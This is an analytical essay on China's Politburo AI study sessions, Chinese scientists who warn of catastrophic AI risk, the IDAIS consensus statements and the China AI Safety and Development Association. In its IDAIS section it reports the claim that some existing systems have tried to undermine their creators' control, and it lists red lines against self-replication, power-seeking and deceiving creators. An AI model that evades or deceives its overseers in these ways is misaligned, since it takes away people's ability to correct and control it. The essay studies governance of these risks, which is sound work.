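# The Politburo's AI study sessions and China's AI safety scientists and institutions

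## What the Politburo study sessions are and what they said about AI risk

The Politburo is the group of about two dozen senior leaders who head the Chinese Communist Party. Every month or two it holds a collective study session, a meeting on a single subject that usually includes an expert lecture and ends with a speech by the General Secretary (since 2012, Xi Jinping). Two of these sessions dealt with artificial intelligence, on 31 October 2018 and on 25 April 2025. Over the same years, a group of Chinese scientists and policy scholars began to warn of catastrophic risks from AI, and in February 2025 they launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It is disputed whether the leadership heard them and whether its words gave their work more room, and much of the dispute concerns two short official texts.

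The warnings concern frontier risk, specialists' term for catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI systems. Such harm could come from misuse, such as someone using a system to help build a weapon, or from loss of control (失控), when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Several governments have responded by founding AI safety institutes (AISIs), which study these risks and often test for them. CnAISDA, a network of existing institutions, calls itself China's counterpart to an AISI.

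### How a session comes about

Hu Jintao started the study sessions in December 2002, soon after becoming General Secretary. *The CCP's Shifting Priorities* (Hart 2021) counts 151 sessions up to June 2021. According to *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (Gore 2020), a session is usually a two-hour meeting in the leadership compound in Beijing, with about 80 minutes of lecture, 30 of questions and discussion, and 10 for the General Secretary's closing remarks.

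Politburo members can propose study session topics from their own policy areas, and party bodies such as the Central Committee's General Office can submit others. The Center for Strategic Translation, which translates Chinese party documents, states as fact that the General Secretary chooses the topics, while Gore and Hart only infer that he has the last word. Hart adds that Xi chairs many of the party commissions that submit topics, which would give him influence over both the proposals and the final choice.

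Once a subject is chosen, the party's Central Policy Research Office works with ministries and institutes to find a lecturer. Gore presumes that it also vets the lecture. According to China Daily (2011), the General Office sends an institution an invitation with an assigned topic three to six months ahead, and the institution nominates a speaker and organises a team. Qin Yaqing, a scholar of international relations who lectured in 2004, recalled preparing for a 45-minute talk over four months, with several mock seminars. There can be as many as three dress rehearsals, according to an anonymous essay that the newsletter ChinaTalk ran shortly after the 2025 session. Organisers also set requirements for the speaker's voice, tone and speed.

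If the 2011 timetable still holds, the invitation for the April 2025 session went out between late October 2024 and late January 2025. ChinaTalk's author suspects that the trigger was DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models caught the leadership's attention that winter. This guess is most plausible if the invitation went out late in that period.

A lecture prepared in this way is unlikely to surprise the people who ordered it, but it can still carry advice, since lecturers usually close with "work recommendations". At least one lecturer believed that his had some effect. Zhang Li, an education ministry researcher who lectured in 2006, remembered a heated discussion of rural schooling, after which subsidies for poor rural students went up. But that is his own account, and it concerns a session under Hu. By Gore's count, all 88 lecturers in Hu's first term were scholars, whereas Xi invited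 35 non-scholars in his first term, many of them officials, and held some sessions with no lecturer. Gore concluded that the sessions were turning into a venue for "policy signalling or political charade". *High Politics in China* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, takes a more favourable view and still lists gathering expert input among their aims.

The General Secretary's speech matters more than the lecture because it sets goals for the rest of the party. After a session on intellectual property in November 2020, the head of the national intellectual property office led staff in studying Xi's remarks. The clearest example of a speech influencing policy followed the October 2019 session on blockchain, the technology of shared digital ledgers. In June 2021 the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content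 and generative AI, issued guiding opinions on the blockchain industry that cited Xi's speech at the session.

Ministries, then, can use a session as authority for what they do later, even if leaders worked out nothing new there. The first AI session, for example, came more than a year after the government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, and ChinaTalk presumes that it served to clarify how officials should carry out the plan. Sessions do sometimes come before action. One on military governance in July 2023 preceded a purge that removed nine generals that December, but even that session more likely announced a decision that leaders had already made.

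Outsiders see almost nothing of the study sessions. The state news agency Xinhua publishes a readout, an official summary that gives the subject, the lecturer and selected remarks by the General Secretary, but leaves out the discussion. The party occasionally releases a full speech when it has a use for it. For example, it published Xi's remarks from a November 2015 session on Marxist political economy in August 2020. Nobody outside the room can therefore say what the two AI lecturers told the Politburo about risk, but outsiders can compare the wording that the party chose to print.

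### The readouts of 2018 and 2025

The comparison relies on two English translations. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, covers the first session in *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) covers the second in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

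| | 31 October 2018, translated by DigiChina | 25 April 2025, translated by CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the session | "current status and trends of AI development" | "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI |
| Words for the danger | "potential risks" | "unprecedented risks and challenges", beside an "unprecedented opportunity for development" |
| What to do about it | "analysis and prevention" | systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response" |
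| Law and ethics | research on legal, ethical and social issues; laws, institutions and moral principles | faster work on laws, policies, application specifications and ethical criteria |
| What needs protecting | "the interests of the people and national security" | not specified |
| Closing formula | "secure, reliable, and controllable" | "safety, reliability, and controllability" |

On the page the 2025 text seems to say much more about risk, because the subject has a paragraph to itself. In 2018 it came near the end of a long paragraph about public services. But the two passages are the same length: two sentences each, and about 75 words in English. What shrank was the text around them. The summary of Xi's speech runs to roughly 1,000 words in the 2018 translation and to fewer than 600 in the 2025 one, so the share that concerns risk rose from about 7 per cent to about 13. (Two different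 translators did the work, so these figures are rough.)

The content changed more than the length did. "Analysis and prevention" covers what officials do before anything goes wrong, while monitoring, early warning and emergency response also include containing a problem after it occurs. "Unprecedented" is also a strong word for a leader whose earlier readout referred only to "potential" risks, though the same sentence applies it to the opportunities first.

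Most of both readouts is about topics other than AI risk. According to the 2018 readout, core AI technologies should be "firmly grasped in our own hands" and AI should be worked into every branch of industry, as well as into medicine, elder care, city management and public security. The 2025 readout is more specific about technology and names high-end chips and foundational software as the things China must master. Three of its six paragraphs on Xi's speech, containing more than half the words, cover chips, research, industry, computing power, subsidies, procurement and talent. Another paragraph, with no equivalent in 2018, offers help to developing countries and calls for global rules and standards. Its headline mentions self-reliance, applications and "orderly" development.

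Neither readout mentions a catastrophic scenario, such as systems escaping human control or AI-assisted weapons. The text doesn't specify whether an early-warning system would watch for a model that resists its operators, a wave of deepfake fraud, or politically unwelcome content. Readers have interpreted the readouts according to what they were looking for. ChinaTalk's author sees the influence of safety-minded scientists in the new wording, while CSET's summary leads with superiority in AI and domestic chips and then mentions risk in a sentence that begins with "However".

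Part of the 2025 language also had a precedent. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a full meeting of the party's Central Committee, adopted a long decision on reform that called for an AI safety supervision system. Such a decision is a formal resolution and carries more weight than a news summary of a study session. ChinaTalk noted that by spring 2025 the call had "yet to bear any substantive fruit". The April session repeated this nine-month-old commitment, putting "supervision" in its title and asking for a better mechanism to carry it out. It added a list of three things to build: monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

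### Two slippery words

The closing formulas in the table differ in English but are all 安全、可靠、可控 in Chinese. The first word, *anquan* (安全), means both "safety" and "security". DigiChina's translator chose "secure" in 2018 and CSET's chose "safety" in 2025, so someone reading only the English might think the leadership's concern had moved from hackers to dangerous machines. English-speaking governments have to choose between the two words. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, but a Chinese translator could use *anquan* in both names. The same ambiguity affects the Third Plenum's "AI safety supervision system" and the name of CnAISDA, where *anquan* can include frontier risk but can also mean data protection, social stability or state security. Only the context can show which meaning is intended, and the readouts provide very little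 context.

"Controllable" (可控) is even harder to interpret, because the 2025 readout uses it in two unrelated ways. In the paragraph on risk, it describes AI that stays under control. In the paragraph on chips, it is part of the phrase "autonomously controllable" (自主可控), which means that China should have hardware and software that no foreign supplier can cut off. An AI system could meet this supply-chain standard and still be impossible to switch off.

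Even the risk paragraph is ambiguous. In CSET's translation, the goal is the controllability "of AI", which could mean that the people running a system can correct or stop it. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, AI *development* is to remain "under effective control", which would mean control of an industry, presumably by the state. Researchers who study loss of control use the first meaning, but a regulator could quote the same line to support licensing rules or content checks.

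### The two lecturers

Gao Wen, who lectured in 2018, is a computer scientist at Peking University and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He also sat on a committee the government had set up that year to advise on its AI development plan, so he was already helping to carry out its policy when he addressed the Politburo. He directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which has military ties. In 2021 he co-authored a paper whose title ChinaTalk translates as "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence", where "security" is another translator's choice. Artificial general intelligence means AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The paper shows that someone the party trusted to brief its leaders took the dangers of such systems seriously enough to write about them, but it appeared three years after the lecture and is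 no evidence of what Gao said in 2018.

Zheng Nanning, who gave the 2025 lecture, is a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, where he co-founded an institute for AI and robotics in 1986. His field is computer vision, and he started a well-known Chinese competition for self-driving cars. He has spoken about risk in general terms, calling AI a double-edged sword, noting that technology has at times served to "even cause disasters for humanity", and asking for help from philosophy, law and the humanities in dealing with the dangers. Since at least 2016, he has also named three great challenges for the field, the third of which is to give machines "self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect" on their own situation. He presented this as a goal, though many people who worry about loss of control would consider it a hazard.

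The ChinaTalk essay finds it notable that both Gao and Zheng have talked about risk, and compares them to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of AI who now warn about its dangers. The comparison seems generous, at least for Zheng. The essay also argues that the organisers pick lecturers to deliver "exactly what Xi expects". If so, the choice of Gao and Zheng is better evidence of what the leadership was comfortable hearing than of who persuaded whom.

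### Has there been a third?

The Politburo had apparently not held a third study session on AI by mid-2026, though the record is missing one session. People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, the party newspaper's table of study sessions under the current Politburo, runs to the 25th, on disaster relief, in April 2026. Only the 20th, Zheng's, has AI as its subject. The closest later sessions were the 23rd, on governing the online environment, in November 2025, and the 24th, on future industries, in January 2026. A list kept by CSIS, a Washington think tank, adds the 27th, on defence, from 30 July 2026. The 26th is in neither list. Six and a half years separated the first two AI sessions, so the lack of a third is weak evidence that the leadership has lost interest.

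## The case that the scientists' warnings reached the leadership

ChinaTalk confidently attributed the stronger wording of April 2025 to the influence of safety-minded experts such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, whose thinking was "finding resonance at the very top of the Party hierarchy". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace took a similar view in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short specialist comments published soon after the session. He described AI safety as "still a minority position in Chinese tech policy circles", but one that was gaining influence.

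The case is that several prominent Chinese experts had publicly warned of catastrophe, that some of them had access to the top leadership, and that the readout then used phrases resembling theirs. The public warnings are easy to document, but the access and the resemblance are weaker evidence than they first appear.

### Four people who warned in public

Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He taught in the United States for many years before joining Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2004, and he is now dean of its College of AI. He has warned about AI as bluntly in China as abroad. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and said that "if we don't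 do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction in the short and long term. The same year, he signed an open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. In a 2024 interview, he said that a superintelligent system "will see humans as humans see ants". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, includes these statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo it compiled to show that China is willing to coordinate on AI risk.

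Xue Lan, a policy scholar, heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He and Yao co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks, published in *Science* in May 2024, according to the University of Oxford (2024). The paper warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. Xue's proposals mostly concern institutions. In April 2026 he and Zeng spoke at a Capitol Hill meeting chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, where Xue suggested "safe zones" where American and Chinese researchers could work together on safety technology and shared risk monitoring, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

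Zhang Ya-Qin was president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, and later founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He and Xue both sat on the planning committee of the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), an international document on priorities for AI safety research.

### The IDAIS statements

All four have signed statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Yao and Zhang convened the first with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The participants warned that future systems might escape human control. They wanted governments to register all models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits of frontier developers. If a system crossed agreed red lines, its operators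 would have to shut down every copy immediately. Leading developers would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The full text is in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from Russell's research centre.

At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the signatories specified the red lines they wanted. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, they said no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. They also wanted to prohibit systems that deceive their creators, carry out cyberattacks or help people build weapons of mass destruction.

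In Venice that September, the group turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) has three main proposals:

- **Emergency preparedness.** National AI safety authorities would agree on model registration, incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans, with an international body to coordinate them.
- **Safety assurance.** Developers would have to present a "safety case", a quantitative argument that a system's design is safe, before deploying a model whose capabilities exceeded set thresholds. Independent auditors would check these cases, and monitoring would continue after deployment.
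- **Verification.** Governments and philanthropists would fund research into ways for states to check the safety claims of developers and, potentially, of one another.

The safety assurance proposal includes "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model may be about to cross a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, while one above it would face much stricter requirements. The term matters for the later argument about wording.

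The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, was about deception. Its statement said that some existing systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. The signatories asked for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that an international body could help to verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start. Two of them worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. Nobody from CAICT had signed any of the first three statements.

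The fifth took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026 and focused mostly on misuse. The statement, reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), predicted that within a year people with minimal resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. It called for legally binding thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. It listed loss of control among the "broader set of risks ahead".

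| Meeting | Yao | Zhang | Xue | Zeng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | signed | signed | not listed | signed |
| Beijing, March 2024 | signed | signed | signed | signed |
| Venice, September 2024 | signed | records differ | signed | signed |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | signed | signed | signed | not listed |
| London, April 2026 | signed | signed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |

The entries for the first four meetings follow the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Zhang is missing from its Venice list, although an IDAIS participant directory marks him as a signatory. He helped convene that meeting, so the omission may be an oversight. For London, Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang.

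Only the first three statements came before the Politburo session of April 2025, so only those could have influenced it.

### How close they were to Xi

Yao's best-known connection to Xi is a letter Xi sent him on 11 June 2024. Xi was replying to a letter in which, according to Xinhua (2024), Yao described his two decades of teaching and research at Tsinghua. ChinaTalk cites Xi's "personal letter of high praise" as a hopeful sign for safety, but its full Chinese text mentions neither AI nor safety. Xi thanks Yao for his teaching and research and asks him to keep training talent and to help China become self-reliant in science and technology. The official English report, Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024), has the same emphasis. Yao had signed the Beijing red lines three months before Xi's reply and evidently hadn't lost Xi's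 favour by doing so, but this doesn't show that Xi had read them.

Xue has had more direct access. He has lectured at three Politburo study sessions, none on AI, most recently on emergency management on 29 November 2019, as the Tsinghua SDG Institute reported. In June 2020 he also spoke at a symposium of experts that Xi chaired, according to Peking University iGCU's *Professor Xue Lan Attends the Symposium Presided over by General Secretary Xi* (2020). The leadership clearly trusted him as an adviser on emergencies. But the 2019 lecture and the symposium both took place more than three years before the first IDAIS meeting, and there is no public record of him briefing the Politburo on AI.

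The scientists also met officials below the very top. On the second day of the Beijing dialogue, they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The account doesn't name the officials, and expressing enthusiasm to visiting Turing Award winners committed them to little. After Venice, Zhang went further, saying in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, "including China", had used IDAIS statements as a reference for their policies and regulations. He would be in a position to know, but he gave no example, and he was speaking about a project he had helped to found.

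Neither of the experts who briefed the Politburo on AI appears on any of the first four IDAIS lists. For Gao Wen this means little, because he lectured in 2018, five years before there was anything to sign. Zheng Nanning's absence is a little more informative, because the party's staff could have chosen Yao for the April 2025 lecture, or brought Xue back for a fourth lecture, but picked someone outside this circle. Helen Toner of CSET noted in DigiChina's collection that the readout did not mention large language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence. She thought the choice of Zheng, whose field is not among those now booming, reinforced the impression that the Politburo had no special interest in these topics. Not signing a statement does not prove a lack of concern, as Gao's 2021 paper shows.

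Singer also concluded from the readout that CnAISDA was "gaining meaningful influence". But planning for the session had probably begun before the association launched, so any influence more likely came through its members' older connections. By June 2025 Singer and colleagues were more cautious, writing that the group "may be influencing" the leadership's thinking.

### Monitoring, early warning and emergency response

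There is no record of who advised Xi on the speech, so the case for influence depends heavily on its language. A ChinaTalk writer thought the readout's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response was closer to a document that CnAISDA had circulated in Paris than to previous party texts. That document referred to early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Venice statement had included the same idea five months earlier, along with calls for contingency plans and post-deployment monitoring, so on a quick reading it contains all three parts of the readout's list.

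But both texts may have taken these phrases from somewhere else, or arrived at them separately, because the phrases are not unusual in Chinese government. The 2019 session at which Xue lectured was about natural disasters and accidents, and its readout already included calls for better "risk assessment, monitoring and early warning" and stronger management of emergency plans. In July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting, China's ambassador to the UN asked the Security Council for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" for AI. MIRI records that he also wanted people to be able to press a stop button at critical moments.

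Writing for DigiChina, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou noted that the exact phrase in the 2025 readout was new, but they found two more precedents for similar mechanisms, in ethics norms for AI from 2021 and in the February 2025 revision of the National Emergency Response Plan. The revised plan came out only two months before the session, so officials drafting the speech would have had a recent government text to follow. Wagner and Zhou concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's position on AI safety. Their conclusion is more persuasive because both work with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes discussions of AI safety and would presumably welcome a bigger shift.

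One of the precedents, the 2021 norms, may count in the scientists' favor. The norms, which called for ensuring that AI is always under human control, were issued by an advisory committee to the science ministry. Xue chaired the committee, and Zeng is a member. If Xi's speech took its language from the norms, it drew on the work of a committee led by one of the four people in question. Xue may also have helped bring the vocabulary of emergency management into AI policy, since he is an expert in both. The influence would then have come through an official committee in Beijing, years before the Venice meeting.

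A better test is to look in the readout for the unusual parts of the Venice statement. A drafter who had worked from the statement might have kept its capability thresholds, safety cases, independent audits or model registration, but none of these is in the readout. The two texts share only what any Chinese emergency planner could have written, as one would expect if officials had applied the standard disaster-management template to a new hazard.

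Somebody still had to decide that AI belonged among the hazards and that its risks deserved the word "unprecedented". Yao, Zeng and the others had been making that case for years, and they may well have helped persuade people who never used their wording. Comparing texts can't detect that kind of influence or show which danger the drafters had in mind. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session covered frontier risks.

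### Whose public good?

The other apparent echo is in the readout's paragraph on international cooperation, where Xi says AI can be a public good that benefits humanity. Singer considered this wording "directly borrowed from international statements" such as the one from Venice. In economics, a public good is something everyone can benefit from without leaving less for others. The scientists applied the idea to *safety*. If one country prevents a catastrophic accident, every other country is safer too, so all of them have a reason to contribute.

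The phrase had a history among these people. The English text from Ditchley Park included "AI safety is a global public good", although the Chinese version used 全球的共同利益, closer to "a common interest of the world". In July 2024 Xue was lead drafter of a report by several Chinese institutions on AI safety as a global public good. The Chinese text from Venice used the technical term 全球公共产品, "global public good", which is also in the title of Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024).

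Xi's phrase was 国际公共产品, an "international public good". Singer's quotation and Xinhua's English report both use "global", which ChinaTalk's author considers a mistranslation. The author argues that the difference matters because "global" treats the world as a whole, while "international" describes dealings between states, which do not have to treat one another equally. On a cynical reading, Xi was offering good terms to countries that work with China on AI. This argument relies heavily on one adjective. A clearer difference is that Xi was talking about AI itself, in a passage about helping developing countries build up their own AI, whereas the scientists were talking about protection from it.

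ChinaTalk's author still finds it plausible that the scientists' phrase influenced Xi's, and it may have. But the Venice statement asked governments to keep safety separate from their competition over AI capabilities, whereas Xi's version can serve as an argument for exporting Chinese AI. If his drafters did borrow the phrase, they left out the scientists' argument.

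## The safety association and the case that policy still serves growth and diplomacy

The scientists' influence on the wording of a speech may be hard to trace, but they also built an institution, CnAISDA, which debuted about ten weeks before the April 2025 session. Hopeful observers take it as a sign that people who worry about catastrophe now have official backing. Sceptics think it exists for foreign meetings and that the government backing it is interested in AI mainly for economic reasons.

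### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. China sent a delegation of academics led by a vice minister and signed the summit's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. According to Singer and colleagues, the new institutes made some of China's leading AI thinkers want one of their own.

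The first outward sign of a Chinese institute came in June 2024, at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed lab. Several Chinese panellists warmed to the idea after comments from Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns on AI risk. In July, the Third Plenum called for an AI safety supervision system, which some people took as encouragement from the leadership. Rival candidates then appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, some with websites that presented them as China's institute. Zeng Yi had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June and later led a municipal institute, Beijing-AISI. In September he showed a United Nations audience a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name.

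Meanwhile, in November 2024, the US Commerce Department held a meeting in San Francisco for the ten founding members of an international network of AISIs. Individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions, but China wasn't a member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) records private speculation that the reason was bureaucratic friction in Beijing, organisers' preference for "like-minded" partners, or a fear of founding an institute and then not being invited. Whatever the reason, not having an institute had helped keep China out of the network, and China set one up about three months later.

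The association launched on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan chaired the event. He said that the association would represent China in dialogue with AISIs around the world, and that its purpose was to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's October 2023 statement of its position on international AI rules. This account comes from *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), published by I-AIIG, Xue's own institute at Tsinghua. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) points out that a vice premier attended the summit as Xi's special representative, several ranks above the official who had gone to Bletchley.

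### A network without a staff

CnAISDA has eight founding members. Tsinghua, Peking University and the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences are academic institutions. BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute are state-backed labs. CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) are think tanks under the industry ministry. Unlike the others, CCID has little connection with AI and coordinates industry bodies such as the semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to represent development and balance the members focused on safety. Zeng's Beijing-AISI isn't a member, but he takes part through the Academy of Sciences.

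The association's address and telephone number are both at Tsinghua University, where Yao, Xue and Fu Ying all work. Fu is a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now heads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). She became the association's public champion, although its website did not mention her at first.

The day before the launch, Fu spoke at a forum in Paris alongside Yoshua Bengio, where someone asked her why China had no AI safety institute. According to CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she replied that China had an equivalent, and had chosen a network so that everyone could take part. Singer and colleagues offer the more political explanation that a network spared the government from choosing one of several competing institutions.

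Fu described two levels of safety concern, the risks of today's applications and those of the technology's future development, and added geopolitics as a third. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that if countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". The scientists would agree that safety depends on cooperation, but coming from Fu, a former diplomat, the argument also casts American restrictions on Chinese technology as a safety problem. Fu also disagreed with Bengio about open-source models, arguing that openness makes flaws easier to find. Many Chinese developers release open-source models, so her position on safety also suited their commercial interests.

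The association's tie to the government is still unclear. In Paris, both Fu and Xue's institute claimed it had official support, but no official confirmed this for five months. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues guessed that the sponsor might be the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's economic planner. In July, an NDRC official, Huo Fupeng, said in Shanghai that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". His statement is consistent with the guess but doesn't prove it, and "support" could mean anything from money to permission.

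The contrast with Britain's institute, using figures from Singer and colleagues' 2025 paper, is stark:

| | UK AI Security Institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | a new government organisation | a network of existing institutions |
| Budget | £50 million a year at its founding | none of its own visible |
| Staff | more than 100, full-time | no dedicated staff visible |
| Testing of frontier models | does its own | none of its own; some members test models |
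| Main work | testing and research at home, and contact with foreign institutes | contact with foreign institutes |

Canada, France and India, like China but unlike Britain, spread the work of an AI safety institute across existing organisations. When France and India announced theirs in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA's founding document did refer to such dangers, so it had a more ambitious subject than some of its peers, though it had few resources of its own.

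### The Paris initiative

The document that CnAISDA presented at the launch has six proposals:

1. A global framework with the UN as the central platform, in which AISIs share best practices and the world can curb the spread of dangerous models.
2. Joint action against misuse, including disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists and organised crime.
3. Scientific consensus on risks and red lines, "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans, and more investment in safety research.
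4. More sharing of information on safety standards and regulation among research institutions, companies and governments.
5. Cooperation on technical safeguards, through research networks and expert panels that identify and assess risks.
6. Help for developing countries with infrastructure, testing platforms and governance.

"Existential" is a much stronger word than anything in the Politburo readouts. But the document is an appeal to the world at large, full of verbs such as "encourage" and "urge", and it sets no duties or deadlines for Chinese developers. It also leaves out the independent audits and model registration in the Venice statement.

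Its most striking phrase is also weaker in Chinese. The English text calls for *thresholds*, which implies a measurable line. The Chinese text, which Singer and colleagues reprint, calls only for early warning (预警) about such systems. The April readout's supposed resemblance to the Paris document is therefore even weaker in Chinese.

The association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think this may be deliberate, to emphasise safety to foreigners and development to the audience at home. However, Tsinghua's English report of the launch uses both orders on the same page, so the association's founders may not have chosen the English order deliberately. The Chinese order is more informative, since balancing development and security is among Xi's core messages and any official would recognise the pairing.

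### What the association has done since

CnAISDA's first major public activity after Paris came in July 2025, when it ran a three-hour session on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main AI event. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), this was the first time that one of the conference's main forums or plenaries had focused explicitly on safety. An executive vice mayor of Shanghai opened the session. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and CAICT released a revised set of voluntary company commitments. Across the whole conference, the number of forums on safety and governance barely rose, from 15 the year before to 16, by Concordia AI's count.

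China sent a smaller delegation to the next big international gathering, the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, than it had to Paris, and made fewer speeches and announcements, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by the AI policy think tank IAPS. In March, experts from CnAISDA joined a meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, a foreign group. The forum's researchers presented designs for international agreements on extreme AI risks and ways to verify compliance (I-AIIG, 2026).

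At the Shanghai conference of July 2026, the association organised a closed-door evening discussion for more than 70 people, including science officials from foreign embassies. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) summarises the discussion. Yao said the risks from frontier AI included misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". Other speakers covered safety benchmarks and a scale for rating the maturity of an organisation's safety work. The association had emphasised dialogue in Paris, but it now says its work includes research on safety evaluation and the development of standards. However, the research presented in Shanghai came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the association still listed the same eight institutions as members.

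### The sceptical case

Most of that record consists of meetings, many of them with foreigners. After the Third Plenum, many observers had expected an institute that would test frontier models at home. China instead built "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system", according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later article by Singer, Elmgren and Guest. This suited the leadership, because China gained a recognised partner for foreign AISIs without imposing a new rule on any Chinese developer. The website was only in English, which is odd for a body that hopes to persuade Chinese officials.

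Beijing has moved faster on AI institutions when it wanted to. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an international AI cooperation organisation, and a year later the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had 29 founding member countries and a headquarters in Shanghai. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) names Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia among them. WAICO's programme focuses mainly on building up AI in developing countries. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's collection on the 2026 conference, called it a pathway for pushing those countries onto Chinese AI. WAICO and CnAISDA are different kinds of body, but the comparison suggests that more political effort went into WAICO.

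The domestic half of the sceptical case rests on the other goals of the Politburo's April 2025 session, AI adoption and self-reliance. Writing in DigiChina's earlier collection, Kristy Loke, then an independent researcher, interpreted the readout as a programme for adoption. She argued that China's leaders think they can win the competition with the United States by using AI across the economy, so they have no need to bet on a race to artificial general intelligence. In her account, the state supplies organisation and resources while the market delivers the breakthroughs. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute put more weight on self-reliance. He saw the call to master chips and foundational software as a direct response to American export controls and the threat of falling behind, and summed up the leadership's mood as "game on for AI supremacy".

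These two readings differ, but safety is secondary in both, and it can even serve growth. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver who can't rely on the brakes can't accelerate with confidence. Ding meant that safety and development are compatible. The analogy is fair, but in it safety is a means to faster development.

Helen Toner's point that the readout does not mention large language models also fits the sceptical case, since a leadership newly alarmed by frontier systems might be expected to mention them. She found the text's consistency with earlier party messages most notable, given how much the technology had changed. But she was careful not to read too much into this, because a readout gives only limited information and China's work on rules for generative AI shows that officials know about the changes. The omission is therefore stronger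 evidence against a sudden change in the leadership's thinking than against concern.

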